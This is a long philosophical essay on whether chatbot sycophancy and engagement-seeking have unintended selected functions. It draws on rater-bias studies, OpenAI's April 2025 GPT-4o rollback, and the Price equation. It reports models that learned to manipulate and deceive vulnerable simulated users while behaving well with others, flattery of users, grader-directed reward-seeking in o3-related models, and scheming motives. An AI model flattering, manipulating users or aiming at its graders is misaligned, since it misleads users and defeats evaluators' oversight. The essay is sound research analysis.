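AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model with rules of this kind and others with rules that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the original values and 36.9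 per cent with their opposites, compared with 37.9 per cent under neutral rules. For supportiveness alone, the gap between the value and its opposite was 6 points. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment shows how the bias could arise but doesn't measure how common it is.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users instead of paid raters. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked only typical conversations could easily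 miss this. Real users may not respond like simulated ones, but OpenAI had a similar case within months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse.

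Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after training many versions of the update, engineers used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Citing four unnamed OpenAI employees, they also report that users in A/B tests preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI confirms that users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model. It lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests generally measure, but doesn't give a return rate for this model.

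Accounts differ about what warnings OpenAI had before it released the update. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to three unnamed employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. The accounts could both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. It is undisputed that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and that, as the company says, it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

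The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, try out some models with volunteers, and block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

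If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, training strengthened agreeableness partly because agreeable replies had pleased users. OpenAI didn't intend this, since its written rules already discouraged sycophancy. The choice between versions is weaker evidence. HH was chosen partly because users liked it, but neither of OpenAI's accounts compares versions that differed only in agreeableness, and better memory might also have brought users back.

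OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from March. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If so, GG's agreeableness, like the green balls in Sober's toy, got through because it came with something else that was being selected, in this case those improvements.

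### Other possible causes

A model might be agreeable even if nobody had rewarded it for agreeing. In much of the pretraining text, people reply to others who share their views, as in letters between friends or comments on a fan forum. A network that learns to continue such text may produce an agreeable reply because that is what usually comes next.

One result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is at least consistent with this. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of someone else made little difference. The models' parameters hadn't changed, so the models were adapting to the prompt, as a text predictor would. Still, earlier reinforcement may have trained them to use profiles this way.

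Imitation and reward can also work together. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training can amplify agreement only if the original model sometimes agrees, and pretraining is an obvious source of that initial agreement. Imitation alone doesn't explain why their model agreed with more mistakes after reinforcement learning.

Agreeableness may instead be a by-product of training for helpfulness. Users are often right, and a helpful assistant should agree with them when they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many such cases could learn to associate agreement in general with reward. The model would then become more sycophantic even if no rater had preferred sycophancy. This could explain much of the pattern in Anthropic's data, but it doesn't explain the votes in Chatbot Arena well, because people there favoured agreement with mistaken moral views.

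Training for warmth may have a similar side effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training language models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Training may tend to produce both warmth and agreement, but Cheng and colleagues found that readers can respond to them differently.

Some apparent sycophancy may also come from following instructions. If a user asks for an analysis of a John Donne poem but attributes it to Sylvia Plath, a model that analyzes the poem without correcting the name may just be doing what it was asked. It can also be reasonable for a model to reconsider an answer when a user objects, because the objection is some evidence that the answer is wrong. Following instructions is a weaker explanation for praise of the soggy cereal cafe, since the user had asked for an opinion, not encouragement.

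The way users express themselves affects how often models agree with them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately an average of 34 per cent of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it. The models might have been treating the user's attitude as an implicit instruction, or they might have learned from ratings that such users dislike being corrected. To tell which, researchers would need to run the same test on a model before and after its training on ratings.

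### Recent scores and attempts to reduce the trait

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a user profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, and some Claude models were close to zero. Adding a profile increased the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Since the researchers wrote the 3,298 test messages to provoke agreement, these figures don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use. The developers have since released newer models.

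The range shows that a chat model needn't be very agreeable, but not that deliberate training against the trait made some models less so, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. Experiments provide more direct evidence that changing the reward can help. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a penalty for agreement from each reply's score and got less sycophantic replies by selecting those that scored highest. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful replies by showing Claude 2's reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

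Such a penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a view by omission.

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but some users found it cold. Four employees said that when Turley declared the "Code Orange", he told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A company could try to restore the warmth without the agreement. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this might not win users back if agreement was what attracted them, and experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth could bring back some of the agreement anyway.

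## The argument that a model trait can have an unintended selected function

A company that keeps the chat model its users like best may not know whether they like its warmth or its agreement. Whichever trait is responsible might then have a function that nobody at the company had in mind. The argument for this possibility has four premises:

1. Candidates differ in the trait.
2. People or training algorithms keep or copy some candidates partly because of an effect of the trait.
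3. An effect that explains in this way why a trait persists or spreads is a function of the trait.
4. The developers did not intend the trait to have this effect.

If all four are true, the trait has a selected function that its developers did not intend.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are about what happened in a particular case, so they need evidence from companies. Premise 3 is philosophical. It is true by definition if "function" means only selected function, but controversial if it means proper function, which would imply that the trait can fail to do what it is for.

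Premise 1 matters mainly as evidence. Like the village potter who knew only one kind of pot, a company with a single model might keep copying it because users like it agreeing with them. Without a less agreeable version to compare it with, though, it would be hard to tell that this was the reason.

### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how the average amount of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For candidate models, it can be written as

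change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w* + mean (*w* × δ) / mean *w*.

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in a candidate, and *w* is the candidate's weight, or how much it contributes to the next generation. δ is the difference between a candidate's successors and the candidate. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the mean of *w* × *z* minus the product of the means of *w* and *z*. It is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to have more weight.

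Suppose a company has four candidate models, which endorse a user's false claim in 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of test conversations. It trains the next model on their replies, taking half from the most agreeable candidate, a quarter from the next and an eighth from each of the other two.

| Candidate | Agreeableness (*z*) | Weight (*w*) | *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
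| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |

The covariance is 0.3125 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If training passes on each candidate's agreeableness unchanged, δ is zero and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.3125.

The covariance can also be zero when the trait decides which candidates do well. Suppose three candidates have agreeableness of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the company gives them weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.5 because it dislikes both argumentative and fawning models. The mean stays at 0.2, although the company chose entirely by agreeableness. A flat average over several releases is therefore weak evidence that nobody was selecting by agreeableness.

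Okasha and Otsuka point out in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the Price equation is a statistical identity, so it holds whatever the causes are. Biologists often treat its first term as the effect of selection and its second as the effect of imperfect copying. But the weights appear in both terms, and the two effects may not be separable.

For example, suppose the company removes the worst flattery from candidate D's replies before training on them, which makes δ −0.1 for D and zero for the others. The second term is then −0.05, and the mean rises by only 0.0125. Without the filter, the mean would have risen by 0.0625, so the filter made a difference of −0.05. With the filter but equal weights, the mean would have fallen by 0.025, so the unequal weights made a difference of +0.0375. These differences add up to −0.0125, but the actual change was +0.0125,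 because the filter acts on the candidate the company uses most.

Such comparisons are harder when a company releases one candidate and discards the rest. The discarded candidates have no successors, so working out what would have happened without selection requires estimating how agreeable any successors would have been.

### Why covariance is not enough

Premise 2 requires that the trait's effect helped cause a candidate's success. In the four-candidate example, D might have received the most weight because it was best at programming. As with Sober's green balls, there would then have been selection of agreeableness but not selection for it. Okasha and Otsuka add that a trait and success can vary together because something else causes both. For instance, better training data might have made D both more agreeable and more accurate.

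Now suppose that half of a company's candidates are plain, and the other half are both warm and agreeable. Plain candidates have an average of 0.6 successors each, and the others 1.4. If we score each trait as 1 when present and 0 when absent, warmth and agreeableness have the same covariance with success, 0.2, so no calculation on these figures can show which trait mattered.

Testing the same candidates on more users wouldn't help. An A/B test can show that one version brings more people back than another, but the traits of each version still come as a package. The company also needs candidates with only one of the two traits:

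| Candidate | Successors if only agreeableness matters | Successors if only warmth matters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm only | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Agreeable only | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Warm and agreeable | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the agreeable but cool candidates achieve 1.4 and the warm but frank ones 0.6, agreeableness is the cause. The reverse result would point to warmth. If both achieve 1.0, each trait adds 0.4. If both achieve only 0.6, agreeableness contributed to the original candidates' success, but only in combination with warmth.

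Such candidates may be hard to make, because training a model to be warm can also make it more agreeable. A company could instead give one model different instructions, but this might also change other things, such as the length of replies. Frank (2013) recommends breaking both the trait and success down into their component causes before putting them into an equation for change. For a chat model, the causes of success might include its speed, its price and its competitors.

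Some of these causes may be impossible to observe. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises Okasha and Otsuka for setting aside hidden common causes for simplicity, since such causes can make the effects impossible to estimate. He also rejects their comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, preferring partial derivatives, which give the change in the result when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To use either method, the company would need to know what else differed between the candidates.

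Supporting premise 2 also requires a record of how the company chose its current model. If the company released that model because it was cheap to run, agreeableness would not explain the choice, however much users turned out to like that trait.

### Few rounds and no offspring

Millikan's definition requires only that later items exist because of what earlier ones did, so a single round of copying can create a function, even though companies may choose between finished models only a few times a year. More rounds mainly provide better evidence of which trait was selected for. If each round has four candidates and the choice has nothing to do with agreeableness, the most agreeable one will win a given round a quarter of the time, but three rounds in a row only once in 64. If agreeableness and warmth always occur together, even a long run of wins can't show which one was selected for.

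Reinforcement learning also goes through many rounds before a company has a finished model to choose. Garson holds that trial-and-error learning can create functions without copying. In his example, a baby learns that a piercing cry is more likely to attract its father's attention, and its tendency to cry that way grows stronger than its tendencies to cry in other ways. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that Garson counts behaviours learned this way among those that Millikan's theory can't capture. A philosopher who thinks functions require copying could still attribute a derived function to the tendency.

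Forks can have selected functions even though they don't reproduce themselves, so the fact that chat models don't either doesn't rule out selected functions for their traits. Whether the copying passes on the trait matters more. Suppose a company keeps serving a model because users enjoy its agreement, then trains a successor from scratch with new raters told to penalise flattery. The old model's agreeableness has a selected function while the company keeps the model for that reason. If the new model is also agreeable, its agreeableness needs a separate explanation.

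### Too many functions

Premise 3 may also imply that some things have functions when they don't. Garson describes the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine, which duplicates any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they gradually replace the rough ones. Schaffner thinks their smoothness has no function, even though the machine copied them because their smoothness helped them fall into the gaps.

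Rocks are a similar problem for Garson's own theory, which doesn't require copying. When rocks tumble down a mountain together, the hard ones last longer and help to break up the soft ones. The rocks therefore affect one another's chances of lasting, which was all Garson originally required of a population. He now adds that members must affect one another through their use of common resources, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. The rocks share no such resource, but candidate models need the same servers and usually compete for a single place as the released version.

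Schaffner's bearings might still qualify if there were only a few gaps and each bearing that fell into one kept others out. Eaton's requirement that people value what an artifact does would exclude them, since a bearing can fall into a gap without anyone valuing it. Users value agreement, so agreeableness could meet her requirement. A trait that raised a model's score only by exploiting a fault in the reward model would not meet it, so on Eaton's view the trait would have no function, however much training strengthened it.

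Eaton's condition is probably too narrow to cover everything that happens in training, but it supports premise 3 in the cases that matter most to users, without requiring a general solution to the problem of rocks and bearings.

### A human veto

Boudry and Friederich stress that people still decide which AI systems to launch, change or abandon. This might seem to imply that a trait survives only if the developers approve of it, and that its function is whatever they approved it for.

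But developers can reject only the traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato breeders whose plants turned poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Although the poison was a by-product and not a function, the example shows that people who control which plants reproduce don't necessarily control the plants' traits.

Garson adds that when a choice creates a function, the function depends on the history of that choice, not on what anyone now thinks or wants. Developers could therefore be mistaken about why they kept a model, just as they could about why it sells.

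A veto can still weaken the case for premise 2. If developers had tested candidate models for flattery and rejected all that showed much of it, they would have been selecting against the trait at that step. Any remaining flattery would probably have survived for some other reason.

### Approval, return or revenue

When an agreeable reply pleases a user, she may come back and later pay for a subscription. Any of these effects could help explain why a company keeps the model, so it isn't obvious which one is the function of agreeableness.

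The same problem arises for animals. Garson reports that, according to the leading theory, zebras have stripes because biting flies avoid landing on them. Fewer bites presumably mean healthier zebras and more foals, yet biologists say the stripes are for deterring flies.

One way to decide which effect a trait was selected for is to ask what would have happened if its effects had not occurred together. A reward model trained on ratings would still favour the replies that pleased people, but a company that compares return rates would reject a version that pleased people more if fewer of them came back. If the company compares revenue, it could reject even a version with more returning users. The selected effect may therefore differ between stages of development, and the same trait can have several functions.

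These functions can conflict. Flattery might win approval from raters who see one reply, but tire people who use the model every day. Harriet Fagerberg has criticised Garson's theory for allowing such conflicts. Garson accepts that an antibody, for example, might have the function of attacking foreign particles because of evolution and the function of attacking healthy tissue because of selection within the body. He replies that traditional selection theories allow conflicts too, because selection can act on individuals and groups in opposite directions.

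The history of selection may sometimes not determine which effect is a trait's function, for example if approval, return and revenue always rose together and the managers looked at all of them without giving any one priority. It would then be reasonable to name approval, the effect closest to the trait. Almost every good feature of a product raises revenue, so naming revenue wouldn't distinguish the function of flattery from that of speed. And if a delighted user cancels his subscription because he has lost his job, it would be odd to say that the flattery failed.

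This preference is partly a convention. But being unsure which effect is the function doesn't imply that the trait has no function, and premise 3 requires only that one of these effects be a function.

### Intending, foreseeing and choosing a measure

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what developers had in mind, and three cases are easy to confuse.

A team might add flattery to its model so that people will come back. The team then intends this effect, and would have a reason to replace the flattery if it stopped working.

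A team might also foresee the effect without intending it. Suppose its model is the best at programming but flatters people, and the staff expect some users to return for the flattery. That effect is no part of their plan, and they would gladly remove the flattery if they could do so without harming the programming. They are like a factory owner who knows that her chimney dirties the neighbours' washing. However, they chose the model for its programming, so premise 2 fails in this case.

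Finally, a team might unknowingly choose a measure that rewards flattery. For example, it might release the version with the highest return rate without noticing that people come back for the praise. In this case, premises 2 and 4 can both be true.

The argument depends on cases where developers select models using a measure. Otherwise, the clearer it is that developers chose a model for what its flattery does, the more likely it is that they intended the flattery to do it. With a measure, developers can respond to a number without knowing that flattery produced it. Similarly, a headteacher who promotes teachers whose pupils get high marks intends the marks to rise, but may reward cheating without intending to.

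The team with the high return rate intended people to come back, but it didn't intend for flattery to bring them back. The conclusion that the trait has an unintended function is therefore weaker than it may sound, because it is compatible with the company getting exactly the result it wanted.

A stronger conclusion, that nobody intended the result at all, is more likely to be true when selection happens through the market. Boudry and Friederich note that competition between companies can lead to outcomes that none of them intended. For example, several small companies might sell models without measuring why customers stay, and those with the most frank models might go out of business.

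A developer can foresee an effect without intending it. A company that has read the research on agreement and ratings can foresee that training on ratings may produce some flattery. If it uses the ratings anyway, it may still want only the accuracy and helpfulness that they also reward. Whether it is as responsible for a foreseen effect as for an intended one is a separate moral question.

### What changes when developers find out

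Suppose the company later discovers that flattery is bringing people back. The discovery doesn't change why the company kept earlier versions, so their flattery still had an unintended selected function. But the discovery can change the function from then on.

Artiga holds that deliberately leaving a thing alone can give it a function, as when someone leaves plants uncut to annoy an allergic neighbour. Likewise, if the company leaves the flattery in place so that people will keep returning, bringing people back becomes an intended function of the flattery. In Artiga's table, this effect then moves from the selected but unintended functions, such as the totem pole's, to those that are both selected and intended, such as the hammer's.

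Knowledge alone isn't enough, because the company may know about the flattery but only tolerate it, since removing it would make the model worse at mathematics. OpenAI's reported reason for going back to GG, the version from March, was of this kind.

To distinguish intention from tolerance, we could imagine an engineer offering the company a free repair that would remove the flattery and change nothing else about the model. A company that merely tolerated the flattery would accept. If the company refused because the return rate would fall, it would be keeping the flattery for its effect on that rate.

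An engineer who notices the flattery but has no say over the release lacks the control that Artiga requires, so her knowledge doesn't give the trait an intended function. The same applies to an outside researcher who publishes a test of the model. But once the managers have read the results, leaving the model unchanged is a choice.

If the company removes the flattery, later versions will have neither the trait nor its function. If it keeps the flattery for a new reason, perhaps because some customers ask for an encouraging tutor, the function may change, as the function of the Basset Hound's ears changed to looking cute.

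### What the theories conclude

The theories disagree about the case in which flattery raises the return rate and nobody at the company has noticed.

| Theory | Is bringing people back a function of the flattery? |
|---|---|
| Designer intention | No. It is a side effect until someone intends flattery to have it. |
| ICE theory | No. Nobody has the belief about flattery that the theory requires. |
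| Deployment function | Yes, if the company deploys the model to keep customers and the account covers traits as well as components. |
| Selection theories | Yes, if this effect explains why the company kept or copied the model. |
| System function | Yes, relative to an account of how the company keeps its customers, whatever the trait's history. |
| Dual-Aspect Theory | Yes, but a marginal one, if the company reproduced the model because of this effect. |

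A theorist of intended function can accept premises 1, 2 and 4 but reject premise 3, and with it the conclusion. Both sides then agree that flattery helped the model to survive, but disagree about the meaning of "function" and the standard that comes with it. The selected function is more useful for explaining why the model flatters people, and the intended function for finding out what the company promised its users.

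Flattery has a function under theories of system function as well as under selection theories, but for a different reason. Under theories of system function, it would have one even if it had appeared yesterday and had never affected a release, so the argument doesn't need its first two premises. For the same reason, having a function in this sense doesn't help to explain how the model came to flatter.

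### How well the premises fit the two traits

Premise 3 is the same for both traits, and it is reasonable for anyone who accepts a selection theory of artifacts. The evidence for the other premises differs between the two traits.

| Premise | Agreeableness | Engagement-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidates differ | Strong | Strong |
| 2. An effect of the trait helped some to survive | Fairly strong for approval, weak for return | Strong at Chai, weak elsewhere |
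| 4. Developers did not intend that effect | Fairly strong for OpenAI's update of April 2025 | False at Chai, uncertain elsewhere |

The best evidence about agreeableness concerns training on ratings. Raters in several datasets tended to favour agreement, and reward models can learn this preference. OpenAI believes that its users' ratings made the April update more sycophantic, even though its written rules were meant to prevent sycophancy. Agreeableness in some chat models therefore probably has the unintended selected function of winning approval. The case that its function is to bring users back is weaker, because no published A/B test compares versions of a model that differ only in agreeableness.

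For engagement-seeking, the evidence that a trait was selected and the evidence that it was unintended come from different products. Chai kept the reward models that prolonged conversations, but prolonging them was its aim. The developers of companion apps that try to keep departing users from leaving may not have intended this behaviour, but there is no record of anyone keeping a version because of it, and the apps use the less effective tactics more often, which counts slightly against selection. General assistants such as ChatGPT fall between these cases. OpenAI tracks whether people return but denies trying to maximise the time they spend, so an unintended function is possible. However, nobody has identified a particular engagement-seeking habit that survived because it raised the return rate.

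## Selected functions, goals and faults

Even if flattery has the selected function of bringing users back, the model doesn't necessarily want them back. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't want to pump. Flattery can likewise help a model survive even if nothing in the model represents the user's return or aims at it.

### Functions, training objectives and learned goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A designer optimises a bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This depends on the system's internal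 workings, so its results alone can't show whether it is an optimiser.

If training produces a network that is an optimiser, the network has an objective of its own, which may differ from the training objective. In symbols,

θ* = argmax over θ of E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[L(π, θ)].

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity after it largest, and E is an average over situations. θ is the network's parameters and π is its behaviour. B is the training objective, such as the score from a reward model, and L is the learned objective. Training searches for parameters whose behaviour scores well on B, so L affects the score only through the behaviour it produces.

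Different learned objectives can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a place where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A network rewarded for lamplight might learn to aim for lamplight or for button presses, and it would press the button equally often either way. They also expect networks to learn convenient substitutes for the training objective. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and company, which are much easier to pursue than the spread of their genes.

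For a flattering chat model, the three things might be as follows.

| | What determines it | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Selected function of the flattery | The effect that explains why the trait survived | Bringing users back |
| Training objective | The score that the algorithm tries to raise | Predicted ratings of single replies |
| Learned goal | What the network represents and pursues | None, or something like sounding supportive |

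In this case the return rate affects only the company's choice between finished models. The network's parameters have stopped changing by then, so training has given it no feedback about which users came back. If the network had the goal of bringing users back, the goal would have to come from another source, such as pretraining text about how businesses keep their customers.

### When learning produces an agent

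Butlin, who counts a network trained by reinforcement as an agent but not its exact imitator, bases this verdict on a general criterion. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. at least some of its responses depend on the input it gets, and it came to respond in this way through a process that involves learning; and
2. this process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

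His main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. It estimates how many points will eventually follow from each move. After a move, it corrects its estimate Q in the direction of

R + γQ(next) − Q(this),

where R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is the estimate for the best following move, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the program values a move at 2, and the move earns nothing itself but leads to a position whose best move is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises. The program thus learns to make moves because of what they make possible. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best does not, because its choices never change its situation, and Butlin doesn't count it as an agent.

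Training on ratings of single replies falls somewhere between these cases. Each token the model writes affects what it can write next, so it might learn to open with a compliment because this makes a highly rated ending more likely. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report that Butlin, in a 2024 paper, accepted such chatbots as agents for this reason, but noted that they are trained on single prompts rather than conversations. By this criterion, they could have the goal of earning a good rating. They could have the goal of keeping users only if their training rewarded longer conversations or later visits, or if they had some other way to choose replies for those effects.

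Chai's system had the function of holding users' attention, but it probably fails the test. Its language model didn't learn from users' reactions, and its reward model learned to predict those reactions from old records, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels.

Passing the test would not show that a model wants anything in the ordinary sense. Butlin says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. According to the slides, he later argued that desire requires more than representing a goal. He used Quinn's example of a man whose mental state makes him turn on radios although he sees no value in doing so.

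### Predicting motives from selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) tries to predict an AI system's motives from the process that selected them. A follow-up post by one of them, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, asks which patterns of thought would lead a system to act in training in ways that help those same patterns to influence its behaviour after release. It describes three main candidates:

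- **Fitness-seekers** aim at having this influence, or at something close to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** aim at it as a means to power, which they can use for almost any long-term goal.
- **Kludges** aim at various things that went along with success in training, such as saying sycophantic things to users.

All of them might flatter equally in training but behave differently afterwards. If users began to give flattery low ratings, a fitness-seeker that noticed would stop, while a kludge might continue. So in a kludge, flattery can have a selected function that the model doesn't pursue. The selection model doesn't specify which kind of motive a given system has. The follow-up also warns that the selection model leaves out a system's own reflection on its motives, which could matter more than training.

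Some models seem to take account of whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests of two versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3. The versions reasoned explicitly about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, and their final action was aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The paper also cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing a model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This result is better evidence of a goal than a high score, because it links the model's internal representation to its behaviour. But the tests of the o3 relatives were designed to provoke grader-directed behaviour, and a model that aims to satisfy a grader need not also aim to make users return.

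### Telling a habit from a goal

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, since a mouse may press a lever because it wants the food or just out of habit. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven. The researchers then tested each mouse on two days, letting it drink freely beforehand. On one day it drank the flavour it had worked for, and on the other day it drank the other flavour. Mice with two days of this training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while those with seven pressed about as much on both test days.

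In another test, the drink came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. The drink had reinforced pressing in both groups, so pressing plausibly had the same selected function in both. But pressing still depended on whether the drink was worth having only in the mice with less training.

A tester could try something similar with a chat model by convincing it that a user can never return, that the user comes back more often after frank advice, or that the company now wants people to use it less. If the flattery serves a goal of bringing people back, it should decline in all these cases. But a model might also stop flattering because it takes such information as a request to stop. It would be stronger evidence of a goal if a model that could no longer use flattery found another way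 to bring the user back, such as leaving a story unfinished, without instructions or further training. Further training has to be ruled out because selection between versions can also find new means to the same effect, even if no version has a goal.

A failure to adapt is harder to interpret. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experiment doesn't reduce the value of an outcome enough, goal-directed actions look like habits. A goal-directed model would also seem to act from habit if it didn't believe the tester or couldn't work out what brings people back. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to avoid confusing inability with lack of a goal by measuring how fully models use their abilities towards a given goal. They found that most models don't use them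 fully.

Goals and something like habits can also occur together. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal, but it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs with no door. The researchers also decoded a rough map from the network's internal activity, including the goal's location, and found that the model's moves broadly fitted it. They note that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems. An equivalent test for flattery would be to find a representation of the user returning and check whether changing it changed the flattery.

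### Two standards of fault

A model that praises bad business plans is faulty if the company intends it to give honest advice. But if the company kept the model because this praise brought users back, the praise is doing what it was kept for. Both judgments can be true, because the first compares the model with what the company intends and the second with the reason the company kept it.

Selection tends to remove versions that fail at the selected function, since those versions lose to their rivals. It doesn't remove failures of the intended function unless somebody measures them and acts on the result. Failures of the intended function can therefore persist from release to release, even if every team is doing its job.

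For a user with a complaint, the intended function is usually the right standard, because it is what the company offered. A company that promised honest answers can't defend the flattery by pointing out that it works. The selected function is more useful to the engineer repairing the model.

### Repair

A company can change the flattering model itself or change what it selects for, and the results differ over time. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users in 40 per cent of replies, and a patch reduces this to 5 per cent. If later training still favours agreement, and each round multiplies the odds (the ratio of agreeing replies to corrections) by 1.5, the model will agree about 37 per cent of the time after six rounds. If later training were neutral, the rate would stay at 5 per cent. If each round instead multiplied the odds by two-thirds, the rate would fall below 0.5 per cent over the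 same six rounds.

An unpatched model would also have stayed at 40 per cent under neutral training. A lasting fall in flattery therefore requires either selection against it or a patch followed by selection that no longer favours it.

Selection happens at several steps, so changing one may not be enough. Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint that stops training from increasing agreement with the user, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. If the resulting candidate models still differed in agreeableness, an A/B test that measures how often users return could favour the most agreeable one. OpenAI faced similar pressure towards agreeableness when some users found the less validating GPT-5 cold.

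*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the fault lies in asking raters which of two replies is better. Their choice doesn't show whether a reply was better or only more agreeable, so collecting more choices won't help. This is a good reason to change the question, but the problem varies between groups of raters. The annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that resisted mistaken moral claims, so changing the raters may help too.

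An experiment could test the prediction about repair. Researchers would train a model to flatter less, make three copies, and continue training them with rewards that favour agreement, ignore it or penalise it. After each round they would test all three on the same held-out prompts. Flattery returning only in the first copy would support the prediction. If it also returned in the second, something else must be producing it, perhaps training for helpfulness. If it returned in none, either the reward hadn't really favoured agreement or the initial training had left too few agreeable replies to reinforce. If a company selects models by how often users return, researchers should also check whether another habit that brings people back has replaced flattery.

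*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how far the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer, and that the later stages of training affect firmness far more. A patch could therefore improve the score on this measure by making the model more stubborn, even with users who are right. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the possibility that training improves test results without changing the motives behind them. The tests should therefore include situations unlike those in the patch.

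### Responsibility for the criterion

The people who decided what to select for are still responsible for the flattery, even though selection produced it. Raters answer the question they are given, and users rate one reply at a time. Only the company sees the combined ratings and can change the selection rule. A company that wanted its model to flatter people is more to blame than one that didn't check, but failing to check can still be negligent. In the social media case, for example, the Los Angeles jury did not have to find that anyone wanted to harm children.

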